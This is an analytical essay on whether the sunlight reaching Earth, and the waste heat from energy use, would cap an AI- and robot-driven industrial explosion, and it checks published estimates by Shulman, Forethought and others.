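# Solar energy reaching Earth as a ceiling on an AI-driven industrial explosion

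## How much sunlight Earth receives and how much energy people use

Sunlight is by far the largest flow of energy on Earth. The planet intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of it, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, several thousand times less. Some AI researchers use this gap to estimate how far an economy run by AI and robots could grow before it had to expand into space. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, has made similar arguments, as has the research organisation Forethought in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

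An industrial explosion is rapid, self-sustaining growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more factories and robots without human labour. Building a factory today doesn't supply the workers to run it, but robots could build both the next factory and the robots to staff it. Forethought pictures an array of factories whose machines make parts for other machines, so that the array as a whole replicates without any single robot having to copy itself. Nobody knows how fast this would happen, but Forethought tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, the stock of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for its most recent doubling.

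Anything that keeps doubling reaches a fixed limit sooner than people tend to expect. If solar capacity kept growing at its current rate, by about 2070 solar panels would absorb more light than the whole planet receives, though Clamons (2025), who makes this calculation in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, expects growth to level off first. Energy is the obvious limit to examine for an industrial explosion because every machine needs it, and Forethought expects it to run short before raw materials do. In this report, an energy ceiling is the largest continuous energy use that Earth could supply or tolerate under stated assumptions, and headroom is that ceiling divided by present energy use.

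### From the top of the atmosphere to the panel

The calculation starts with the solar constant, which is the power of the sunlight that falls on one square metre facing the Sun, above the atmosphere, at Earth's average distance. *A new, lower value of total solar irradiance* (Kopp and Lean, 2011) puts it at 1,360.8 watts, give or take half a watt. Older books give about 1,365. *Greg Kopp's TSI Page* attributes the difference to the design of earlier satellite instruments, which let in two to three times as much light as the measurement required and so picked up stray reflections. A better instrument, launched in 2003, read 0.35% lower. Other scientists at first took this for an instrument error, but three later satellite instruments have confirmed the lower value. Despite its name, the solar constant varies slightly over the sunspot cycle, according to NASA.

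Earth blocks as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius would. The radius is 6,371 km, so the disc has an area of 1.275 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and

1,361 W/m² × 1.275 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W.

This is the solar input. In larger units it is 174 petawatts (PW), a petawatt being 10¹⁵ watts or 1,000 terawatts (TW).

Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so the average over the whole planet, including the night side and the poles, is a quarter of the solar constant, or 340 watts per square metre. According to the 2021 assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, clouds and air reflect about 75 of those watts back to space, and the atmosphere absorbs another 80. The remaining 185 reach the surface, which reflects 25 and absorbs 160. Earth therefore reflects 100 of the 340 watts, which gives it an albedo (the share of sunlight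 that a planet or surface reflects) of about 29%.

Multiplying these averages by Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres gives totals of about 122 PW remaining after reflection and about 94 PW reaching the surface. The surface now absorbs only 82 PW of that, but 94 PW is the better figure for solar power because a panel can catch light that sand or snow would have reflected.

Land covers 29% of the planet and receives an average of 184 watts per square metre, almost the same as the sea, or about 27 PW in total. Panels covering all of it, including Antarctica, farmland and cities, would yield about 5.5 PW of electricity at 20% efficiency, which is Clamons's figure for a modern, though not state-of-the-art, solar farm. A cell made of a single material can in theory convert about a third of ordinary sunlight, which would raise the yield to 9 PW. Covering the oceans as well would more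 than triple the total.

### What people use

World energy supply in 2025 was 655 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s annual *Global Energy Review 2026*. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is an average rate of 20.8 TW. The other standard reference, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, gives a lower total of just over 600 exajoules, or 19 TW. The two organisations nearly agree on fossil fuels, at around 520 exajoules. Almost all of the difference is in other sources, probably because the IEA counts more firewood and other solid biomass. A figure of 20 TW is close enough to both totals for this report.

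These totals measure primary energy, the energy that enters the economy before anyone converts it into a useful form. As Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, statisticians count coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel by the energy that goes in, but wind and solar power by the electricity that comes out. Roughly two-thirds of all primary energy turns into waste heat before it moves a car or lights a room. Electricity is a much smaller quantity. The IEA puts world generation in 2025 at 32,132 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.7 TW, of which solar panels supplied about 0.3 TW.

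A solar economy running on electricity from panels would not have to replace today's 20 TW of primary energy watt for watt. An electric car, for instance, needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. If savings were that large everywhere, about 7 TW of electricity could replace the 20 TW of primary energy. The 5.5 PW from panels on land would then be nearly 800 times present needs, rather than the roughly 270 times found by comparing it with primary energy. The higher ratio is probably too generous, since some uses, such as high-temperature industrial heat, save much less energy when they switch to electricity.

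Published ratios of sunlight to human energy use vary widely, mostly because of rounding and differences in which quantities are compared. The solar input divided by 20 TW is 8,700. Forethought rounds the sunlight up to 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and divides by 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives 10,000. Using 10¹³ watts for human use, which was about right around 1980, gives 17,000 to 20,000. Counting only the sunlight that reaches the surface gives 4,700, which a writer may report as "thousands".

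Sources sometimes measure different quantities, too. Clamons writes that the atmosphere absorbs or reflects about half of all sunlight, enough to power civilisation 16,000 times over. That number appears to come from dividing by electricity use alone; dividing by primary energy use would give about 3,000. The same essay gives 122 PW as the sunlight that reaches Earth, but that is the amount left after reflection.

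### Energy sources other than direct sunlight

The table gives round numbers for the main energy sources other than solar panels. Some are flows, which nature renews at a fixed rate, and others are stocks, which people can use up as fast as they can build the power stations.

| Source | Type | Approximate size | Compared with the solar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Flow, driven by sunlight | 1 PW in the whole atmosphere | 0.6% |
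| Photosynthesis | Flow, driven by sunlight | 0.1 PW (10¹⁴ W) stored in new plant matter | Under 0.1% |
| Geothermal heat | Flow from Earth's interior | 47 TW | 0.03% |
| Tides | Flow, driven by the Moon and Sun | 3.7 TW | 0.002% |
| Fossil fuels | Stock, proven reserves | 4 × 10²² J | 3 days' worth |
| Nuclear fission | Stock, uranium in seawater, fully used | 4 × 10²⁶ J | 70 years' worth |
| Nuclear fusion | Stock, deuterium in seawater | 2 × 10³¹ J | 3 million years' worth |

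Wind and photosynthesis run on sunlight, so their power is already part of the 174 PW. Estimates collected by Clamons show wild land plants fixing about 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year and ocean plankton about the same amount. Sugar stores about 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, so photosynthesis stores energy at a rate of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ watts. (Clamons's energy figures are five or six times lower, apparently because of an error in converting carbon to glucose.) Geothermal heat and tides add to the energy from sunlight, but all the heat leaving Earth's interior is only about twice what people use today, and the tides carry less than a fifth of what people use.

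Sunlight does not limit how fast people can use stored energy such as fossil and nuclear fuels. Fossil fuels still could not sustain a much larger economy, because proven reserves hold only as much energy as Earth intercepts from the Sun in three days. Nuclear fuel could last if extracting it from seawater became practical on a huge scale, but the tighter limit would then be the heat that reactors release. An energy ceiling based on sunlight therefore applies to a solar-powered economy, and a nuclear-powered one needs a separate calculation.

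### From headroom to doublings

For a growing economy, the useful way to express headroom is as a number of doublings. After n doublings, energy use is 2ⁿ times what it was at the start. It reaches the ceiling when 2ⁿ equals the headroom h, so

n = log₂(h).

With present use at 20 TW, the stages worked out above come to:

| Energy ceiling | Power | Headroom | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solar input | 174 PW | 8,700 | 13.1 |
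| Sunlight left after reflection | 122 PW | 6,100 | 12.6 |
| Sunlight at the surface | 94 PW | 4,700 | 12.2 |
| Sunlight on land | 27 PW | 1,400 | 10.4 |
| A tenth of the solar input | 17 PW | 870 | 9.8 |
| Electricity from 20% panels on all land | 5.5 PW | 270 | 8.1 |

Thirteen doublings is a lot by historical standards. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has grown sixfold in the last 75 years, which is 2.6 doublings.

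The power values in the table span a factor of more than 30, or five doublings. If an estimate of the ceiling is wrong by a factor k, the date of reaching it moves by log₂(k) doubling times. That is one doubling time for a factor of two, 3.3 for a factor of ten, and 6.6 for a factor of a hundred. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of the solar input after just under 10 years and all of it after 13. At that rate, the correction to the solar constant that scientists at first took for an instrument error would shift the date by less than two days.

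The doubling time matters far more. World energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, according to the IEA, and at that rate it doubles every 54 years. The same 13 doublings would take about 700 years, and the same tenfold error in the ceiling would change the time needed to reach it by almost two centuries.

If growth sped up along the way, the exact ceiling would have even less effect on when energy use reached it. Forethought thinks it likely that the number of robots would double between one and five times for each doubling of their growth rate. If we take three as a middle value, assume energy use grows in step with the number of robots, and start with a doubling time of one year, thirteen doublings take 5.7 years and ten take 5.4. A tenfold error in the ceiling would therefore shift the date by about four months.

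This arithmetic starts from the whole world's energy use, but a robot economy would start smaller. If the self-replicating part used 1% of today's energy when it took off, it would need between six and seven extra doublings to reach any of these ceilings. An error in the estimated ceiling has only a logarithmic effect on the date growth stops, but a proportional effect on the economy's final energy use. An economy that stops at a tenth of the solar input has a tenth of the energy of one that uses it all, even if the two stop growing within a few years of each other. Energy use alone doesn't determine how much that economy could produce, because output can grow faster than energy use. Over the 75 years in which energy demand grew sixfold, the world economy grew 14-fold.

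## The case that sunlight leaves room for growth of several hundred to a thousand times

Shulman (2020) first made this case about solar power in general. *Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations* estimates that covering most of the planet, including the oceans, with very good solar panels would supply over a thousand times the energy civilisation used at the time, and over a hundred times the energy plants store.

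The estimate assumes that the whole system eventually turns 30% or more of sunlight into electricity or fuel. Commercial panels had passed 20%, and the best laboratory cells, which stack six layers that each absorb a different part of the spectrum, had reached 39% in ordinary sunlight and 47% in concentrated sunlight. Fuel is harder to make efficiently. Shulman cites a 2011 comparison in the journal *Science* in which systems using panels of about 18% efficiency stored only 10 to 11% of the sunlight as hydrogen, because splitting the water wasted some energy and the panels' output did not quite suit the equipment. So 30% is plausible for electricity, but for fuel it assumes much better technology.

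### Checking the factor of four

Before applying any efficiency, Shulman reduces the solar input by "about a factor of four" to allow for clouds, the atmosphere and the angle of the Earth. That reduction looks too large. The 174 PW is the sunlight that crosses a flat disc, so it already allows for the angle, and 94 PW of it reaches the surface, a reduction by a factor of 1.9. Dubai Future Foundation's *Harnessing the Sun* (2024), citing NASA, puts the share reaching the surface at 51%, which implies a factor of about two.

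Earth's surface area is four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, so Shulman may have counted the planet's geometry twice. He does point out that night lowers the average sunlight per square metre without lowering the total, so he was aware of this possible error. But nothing else he lists would account for the missing factor of two.

If this is a mistake, it makes the estimate too cautious. A quarter of the solar input is 43.5 PW, and 30% of that is 13 PW, or 650 times present use. Panels would need to be 46% efficient to reach 1,000 times present use. If the starting figure is 94 PW instead, 30% gives 28 PW, or 1,400 times present use. Reaching 1,000 times would then take panels at 21% efficiency covering the whole planet, or cells at 40% covering a little over half of it.

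This result depends on the oceans. Land receives only 27 PW, so even covering all of it with 47%-efficient cells would yield less than 13 PW, about 630 times present use.

### Why anyone would build so much

Shulman did not expect cheap panels to bring this about by themselves. Solar panels follow an experience curve, meaning their cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If that percentage is 20%, a five-thousandfold increase in solar energy would make it about 15 times cheaper; at 30%, about 75 times. But Shulman guessed that a tenfold fall in electricity prices would raise consumption "at least severalfold", which is far short of a thousandfold.

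The main obstacle to spreading solar panels across the planet is the cost of labour and equipment. The energy payback time of solar panels, the time they take to produce as much energy as their construction consumed, was already around a year. Financial payback took several times longer because energy is only a small part of a panel's cost. For panels to spread that widely, the other costs would have to collapse or demand would have to rise for some separate reason. Shulman suggested this could happen through a few centuries of population growth, or through AI and robots taking over the work. He wrote that an AI economy that started out using up to ten times today's energy would still have room to grow by "a couple orders of magnitude", perhaps very quickly.

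Shulman explained how the work might be automated in the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year. If it built the same weight of robots instead, it could make about a billion human-sized ones a year. Those robots would build more factories and more robots. Doubling everything in a year means paying for a whole factory out of one year's output instead of ten, which raises capital costs about tenfold, but Shulman expects automation, larger scale and better technology to lower costs by about as much. He concludes that the robot industry could double in a matter of months. He cites cyanobacteria, which run on sunlight and can double in a day, as proof that faster doubling is possible.

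### A million watts per person

The best-known version of the argument comes from a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Shulman takes the solar input as 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and supposes that people harvest 5 or 10% of it. He says that would give each of 8 billion people a million watts. People now use about 2,500 watts each. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a body on 100, so a million watts could power 50,000 machines that each do the work of a brain or 10,000 human-sized robots, but not both.

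The exact figures are somewhat higher than Shulman's round ones:

| | 5% of 2 × 10¹⁷ W | 10% of 2 × 10¹⁷ W |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 10 PW | 20 PW |
| Headroom over 20 TW | 500 | 1,000 |
| Power per person | 1.25 million W | 2.5 million W |
| Brain equivalents per person, at 20 W | 62,500 | 125,000 |
| Or robots per person, at 100 W | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Share of Earth's surface needed, 20% panels | 53% | More than all of it |
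| Share of Earth's surface needed, 40% panels | 27% | 53% |

The five or ten per cent is a share of the sunlight above the atmosphere, and the table counts it as electricity. With the panels now common in solar farms, generating the lower figure would mean covering about half the planet, and the higher one would be impossible.

Shulman also estimates what this labour would earn. A brain equivalent working all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, would earn $876,000. Fifty thousand of them would earn $43.8 billion a year. Shulman says more than $50 billion, apparently because he rounds the annual wage up to a million dollars. His figure is correct if the energy budget isn't rounded, since it then supports 62,500 brain equivalents, which would earn about $55 billion.

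Neither number is a forecast of income. The dollar figure shows how much skilled work the energy could support at today's prices, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone would pay for that work. At $44 billion per person, the world's cognitive labour would be worth around three million times the present world economy, from only 400 times the energy. Wages could not stay at $100 an hour with so many workers. Shulman himself argues that if energy becomes a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful and cognitive labour millions of times more plentiful, a lawyer's time must become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast.

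### Whether machines can match biology

All of this assumes that machines use energy, in Shulman's words, "at least as good as biology". For computing, this may not be far off. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule, and that a brain performs 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would take such chips roughly 100 watts. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the chips would need to become five times more efficient to match it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, estimates that ordinary chips could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. The weak point is the estimate for the brain, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to do what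 a brain does. If it took a hundred times more, matching the brain would require most of that possible improvement.

The estimate for robots is harder to judge. A human body averages 100 watts over a day that includes sleep and rest, so a robot working around the clock might well need more. The budget also excludes the energy used by the mines, smelters and factories that would make and maintain the robots. If each robot required as much energy in total as a person uses today, a million watts would support 400 robots per person instead of 10,000. That is probably too pessimistic, because robots don't need heated homes or leisure travel. Still, the true number could easily be several times lower than Shulman's, even if robots become as efficient as human bodies.

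### Why plants leave most of the sunlight unused

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 2024 interview, asked whether it was surprising that evolution had come nowhere near these limits. Plants and plankton have had billions of years to spread, yet they store only about a thousandth of incoming solar energy, which might suggest that something prevents anyone from using much more.

Shulman answers that plants run short of other things before they run short of sunlight. In most of the ocean, nutrients sink out of the sunlit water, and plankton cannot work together to pump them back up. Life is abundant only near coasts and where currents return the nutrients to the surface. A third of the land is desert, where lack of water limits growth. Even on good farmland, pests and poor soil hold plants back, and fields may have no crop for part of the year.

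Plants also use sunlight inefficiently where they grow well. They can use only about half the wavelengths in sunlight, convert about 30% of the energy in those to chemical energy, and then use some of that to stay alive. The best plants and algae reach 3 to 6% efficiency at their peak. *Empowering the Earth system by technology* (2020) gives efficiencies of under 3% for photosynthesis and about 20% for solar panels, and puts the theoretical limit for using sunlight above 70%.

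Clamons agrees that light rarely limits plants, and adds nitrogen, phosphorus, iron and silica to the list of limiting factors. He estimates that all plants, plankton and solar panels together take up about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. Correcting his conversion from carbon to energy raises this to about 1.5%, which doesn't affect the argument.

Energy could also relieve some of the shortages. Shulman imagines solar-powered desalination making the Sahara fertile. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene* (2022) estimates that desalination plants could match nature's production of fresh water with about 6 TW. This is almost a third of all the energy people use today, but less than a thousandth of a 10 PW supply.

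This is a good answer to the suspicion that sunlight is unusable, but it is less reassuring about growth in general. The biosphere is the only known self-replicating machinery that has spread over the whole planet, and shortages of materials stopped it when it was using about a thousandth of the solar energy. Robots need different materials from plankton and can dig and pump for them, but the example gives no reason to assume that they will run out of energy first.

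### The unclaimed oceans

Most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica. Shulman's high ceiling comes from the sunlight over the oceans, and he expects countries to compete for it. He notes that all states' territory together covers less than half of Earth's surface, and that the international system has never allocated the rest because it has been worth so little. That area would become valuable in an economy limited by energy. A country with a lead of about a year in robotics could fill the open sea with floating solar platforms without taking anyone's land, and it might keep them after its rivals caught up technologically.

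The sea is somewhat less available than this suggests. Under the law of the sea, coastal states control energy installations up to 200 nautical miles from shore, an area that covers over a third of the ocean. Floating panels also cost more. Shulman quotes an estimate of 10 to 15% extra on calm inland water and expects higher costs on the open ocean. He adds that a rich society might prefer to leave the oceans empty.

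If solar energy were collected only on land, the amount per person would vary enormously between countries. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, so the average sunlight for land would give each person 23,000 watts before losses in the panels. Singapore would have to import energy to reach a million watts per person. Australia has about three people per square kilometre, and the same calculation gives some 60 million watts per person.

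### Forethought's estimate of the fastest growth

*The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought labels a rough research note, uses almost the same energy budget, but to estimate how fast robots could be multiplying by the time they reached the limit. The estimate has three steps.

The case starts with the one-year doubling time. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, so if all that output were new capital, the stock would double in two years. (The note gives the dollar amounts in billions, which must be a mistake for trillions, but the ratio is the same.) Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. As a cross-check, a $100,000 humanoid robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of rapidly building new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and removing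 the cost of human cognitive labour brings it back to about one year. The same Forethought appendix ends by giving the initial doubling time as "a few years", which is not entirely consistent with this estimate.

Five per cent of the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaching Earth is 10¹⁶ watts, enough to power 10¹⁴ robots at 100 watts each. This is 12,500 robots per person, close to Shulman's 10,000, but the two estimates are not independent because both use the same figures for sunlight, the 5% share and the human body's power use. Two months earlier, in its note on physical limits, Forethought had estimated that energy capture could increase about 3,000 times. From a base of 20 TW, that would be 60 PW, or nearly two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the surface, a much larger share than the best laboratory cells can convert.

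The last step applies experience curves. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so reaching 10¹⁴ would take a billionfold increase. If the doubling time halves after every one to five doublings, as Forethought expects, then over that increase it would fall from a year to a few days at the slow end, a few hours in the middle, and less than a second at the fast end. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the curves cannot hold that far. Forethought takes the result as support for a more cautious figure of days or weeks, based on how fast animals multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

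The estimate assumes that energy will limit growth before raw materials do. Forethought defends this assumption in a footnote, arguing that resource shortages have never capped economic growth because people have found substitutes, used less or mined better. It adds that human bodies show something as capable as a robot can be made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. The historical argument is fair, but it covers much less growth in energy use than the 500-fold increase at issue here. The argument from the body is about what technology might eventually achieve, but the first generations of robots will need metals. At 70 kg each, 10¹⁴ robots would weigh 7 trillion tonnes, which is several thousand years of steel production at today's rate. Forethought accepts that materials could be a bottleneck along the way.

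### Applying the same curves to energy

The number of humanoid robots has room to grow by nine orders of magnitude because they are new and very few exist. The power stations, mines and factories they depend on already exist in large numbers and cannot grow nearly as much. Energy supply can grow only 500-fold, from 20 TW to 10 PW, before it reaches Forethought's own limit.

Forethought did not apply its curves to energy, but it is easy to do. If the doubling time starts at T₀ and halves after every k doublings, then after growth by a factor h it is

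T = T₀ / h^(1/k).

Every row of the table uses T₀ = 1 year. The table includes a row for the roughly 4 million factory robots because Forethought's six-year figure for the latest doubling refers to them, not to humanoids.

| What grows | Growth to the limit | Final doubling time, k = 5 | k = 3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots, from 100,000 | 1 billion times | 6 days | 9 hours | 0.03 seconds |
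| Factory robots, from 4 million | 25 million times | 12 days | 30 hours | 1.3 seconds |
| Energy supply, from 20 TW | 500 times | 3½ months | 6½ weeks | 18 hours |

With the slow and middle curves, energy supply would still take about six weeks to three and a half months to double when it reached the limit. The 18-hour doubling time in the last column depends on costs halving with every doubling of production, which is much faster than solar panel costs have fallen. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman guesses that energy supply would double about every month once the technology has improved by another factor of ten or so.

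The energy row is probably the better guide, since robots could not keep doubling every few hours if their power supply took weeks to double. Forethought's main caveat is similar. The calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, and if any of these improved more slowly than robots and had no substitute, it would slow everything else.

Like errors in the ceiling, the choice of row barely changes when growth reaches the limit. On the middle curve, energy supply reaches it in a little over five years and humanoid robots in six.

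## The case that waste heat sets a lower limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and that heat can leave the planet only as infrared radiation. Earth has to warm up to radiate more. An economy that kept growing might therefore overheat the planet before running short of energy.

### How added heat warms the planet

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates per square metre as σT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Earth absorbs 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its temperature is steady when it radiates the same amount:

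σT⁴ = 240 W/m², so T ≈ 255 K, or −18 °C.

The surface averages about 15 °C (288 K) because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared radiation and send part of it back down. If people release an extra q watts of heat per square metre, the planet warms until it radiates 240 + q watts per square metre.

Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, 1% more heat raises the temperature by only about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 °C at the surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) uses this simple relation and warns that it probably underestimates the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground. The IPCC's 2021 assessment, which includes such feedbacks, estimates that doubling carbon dioxide traps 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. That is 1.3 watts per square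 metre for each degree, so the same heat causes about two and a half times as much warming as in the simple relation.

A further 2 °C of warming would therefore take about 2.6 watts per square metre. Over Earth's whole surface this comes to 1.3 PW (1.3 × 10¹⁵ watts), which is 65 times present energy use, or six doublings. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity gives 1.0 to 1.6 PW, less than half a doubling either way. Accepting 4 °C instead of 2 °C would allow one more doubling.

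Balbi and Lingam put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. Removing all of those gases would offset about 1.4 PW of waste heat, which would roughly double the room for growth.

### Why solar power adds less heat

The 1.3 PW limit applies to heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface, such as the heat from fossil fuels, fission and fusion. Sunlight warms the planet whether or not it passes through a panel and a motor first. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason, and Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, count renewable energy as adding no heat at all. (They do count power beamed down from solar satellites, since that sunlight would have missed Earth.)

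This is only partly true for panels on the ground. Panels are usually darker than the land they cover, so they absorb light that the land would have reflected back to space. The extra heat is the sunlight falling on the panels multiplied by the drop in albedo.

Panels covering all land would yield 6 PW of electricity at an efficiency of about 22%. If they lowered the land's albedo by 0.15 under average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, each square metre would absorb an extra 30 watts, for a total of about 4.5 PW. This is an upper estimate, because the average sunlight on land is nearer 184 watts per square metre, which gives 4.1 PW, and the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway. An extra 4.5 PW of heat would eventually warm the planet by nearly 7 °C. Staying within 2 °C would limit panels to about 30% of the land and their output to 1.8 PW, or 90 times present energy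 use.

The drop in albedo is the least certain number here, and it depends on the site. Bright desert sand may reflect a third of incoming light, while a dark forest may reflect little more than a panel does.

Reactors supplying the same 6 PW of electricity would release 18 PW of heat, four times as much as the panels. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, note that a typical coal plant gives off two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, and that nuclear plants do no better. The electricity turns into heat as well. Within the 2 °C limit, such reactors could supply only about 0.4 PW of electricity, and even perfectly efficient ones could supply no more than 1.3 PW.

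Panels at sea might add almost no heat, because open water reflects only about 6% of sunlight, roughly as little as a panel. Generating 10 PW at 22% efficiency would take two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the sea surface. If the panels were as dark as water, they would add nothing to the planet's total heat. Each percentage point of difference in reflectivity would add or remove about 0.45 PW, a third of the 2 °C allowance, so panels slightly more reflective than water would cool the planet. This calculation leaves out changes in evaporation and cloud, which could be large if panels covered most of the ocean. Still, waste heat appears to be a weaker objection to Shulman's ocean-based ceiling than to solar power on land.

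Balbi and Lingam find that solar power could add as little as 30% of the heat from fuels supplying the same energy. Their figure assumes perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels that replace a surface with an albedo of 0.3, that of the whole planet. That albedo is too high for the ground, which makes the heat estimate too high, because clouds and air do three-quarters of the planet's reflecting and would still do so above the panels. But real panels convert only about a fifth of the light, so they need a larger dark area for each watt of electricity and add more heat. In the land example the second error is larger, and the added heat equals 75% of the electricity.

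### Offsetting the heat with reflectors

Shulman accepts that waste heat limits energy use and proposes offsetting it with reflective surfaces. Under average sunlight, raising a surface's albedo by 0.5 would make it reflect about 90 more watts per square metre. Offsetting 1.3 PW would take 14 million square kilometres of these surfaces, roughly the area of Antarctica. Offsetting the 4.5 PW from panels on all land would take nearly 50 million, and since the panels would occupy the land, the reflectors would have to cover about a seventh of the ocean. Both areas would be larger in practice because some of the reflected light would not escape to space.

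Building the reflectors would be an enormous project, but they would need only a third of the panels' area and are much simpler to make, so an economy that could build the panels could probably build the reflectors too. Better panels might make the reflectors unnecessary. About a fifth of the energy in sunlight at the ground is in wavelengths too long for silicon to convert, and panels that reflected those wavelengths could cancel a 0.15 drop in albedo.

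Reflectors help much less if the energy comes from reactors, because that heat has no natural ceiling. Each doubling of nuclear power would require twice the reflecting area.

### Models of slow growth

Most published models estimate how long ordinary economic growth could last. In the best known, *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy (2022) assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, counts all of it as added heat, and adds a fixed 33 °C for the greenhouse effect. Under these assumptions, Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. By then people would be releasing about 260 PW, more than the whole solar input, so a solar-powered economy on Earth could never reach that point. Murphy uses the calculation to argue that growth in energy use must stop, and thinks it will probably stop much sooner for other reasons.

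Hein and Rudelle choose a lower threshold, 7 °C of total warming, beyond which they think the damage would prevent further growth. Greenhouse gases account for 2 to 5 °C of this, leaving 2 to 5 °C for waste heat. In their climate model, 3 to 7.6 PW of non-solar power would cause that much warming. With the IPCC's climate sensitivity, 1.3 to 3.3 PW would be enough.

The paper then extrapolates the historical relation in which economic output grows as energy use to the power 1.48. At 2% economic growth, the world reaches the limit within a few centuries at best. Renewables barely help, because competition for land limits them to between 23 and 114 TW. That range is far below what solar panels could physically supply, though it may suit an economy like today's.

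Balbi and Lingam model energy use growing at 1, 2 and 3% a year from its level in about 1800. They consider warming of 6 °C, which might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and 42 °C, at which the planet could begin to lose its oceans to space. Even at 1% growth, Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the starting date. Solar power postpones this only modestly, since cutting waste heat to 30% of what it would otherwise be allows less than two more doublings of energy use.

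*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) focuses on how much energy a growing economy needs. Between 1965 and 2020, income per person grew by 1.73% a year and population by 1.54%, while output per unit of energy improved by 1.2%, so energy use grew by 2.07%. If population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would grow by 0.53% a year, and the heat limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away.

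Their fuller model can't support a confident date for reaching the limit, because the result depends heavily on how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. When the parameter for this is 2.5, the median of an earlier study's estimates across industries, the economy reaches the limit in less than 100 years. At 1.045, which roughly reproduces past growth, it takes about 300 years. At 1.0 it takes more than 1,000 years, and at 0.9 the economy never reaches the limit.

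Abbot and Malani also dismiss blocking sunlight as a remedy, because exponentially growing waste heat would soon overwhelm it. This is true for their threshold, the boiling point. Blocking all the sunlight Earth now absorbs would remove 122 PW, and adding that to the 260 PW needed for boiling allows only half a doubling more. Blocking sunlight would help much more with a 2 °C limit. A sunshade would need to block only about 1% of the absorbed sunlight to offset 1.3 PW of waste heat. That share would double with each further doubling of waste heat, so blocking could allow six or seven doublings at most, and it would ruin agriculture and solar power long before then.

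In Curtis and Lugauer's model, waste heat damages the economy as it accumulates. Technology improves by 1.9% a year, and the heat released per unit of output falls by 0.4% a year. Growth slows gradually rather than collapsing suddenly, until output grows only as fast as the heat per unit falls. The simulated warming of 1 to 2 °C by 2100 looks far too high, though. If today's waste heat of 0.04 watts per square metre grew by 1.5% a year, it would reach only about 0.13 by then, enough for roughly 0.1 °C of warming.

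In this model, faster growth would require much faster efficiency gains to keep the temperature steady. If output doubled every year, heat per unit of output would have to halve every year. At that growth rate, ten years of the efficiency gains in Abbot and Malani's data would delay the limit by only about two months.

### Arguments that bring in AI

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block AI-driven explosive growth this century. The limits it lists, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy of computing, are remote. Waste heat is a closer limit, but the six doublings of energy use it allows would still be a 64-fold increase.

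Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, applies Murphy's argument to a superintelligence that raises economic growth to 35% a year. Energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, at 31.5%, and after about 30 years reaches the level that would boil the oceans. (The paper also gives 26 years, but that comes from dividing by 35% instead of 31.5%.) Naudé doesn't separate solar heat from other heat and says that even fully renewable growth would boil the oceans. That cannot be right, because the calculation requires 220 PW of added heat and Earth intercepts only 174 PW of sunlight. Even at 220 PW, heating all the oceans' water to 100 °C would take roughly another 80 years.

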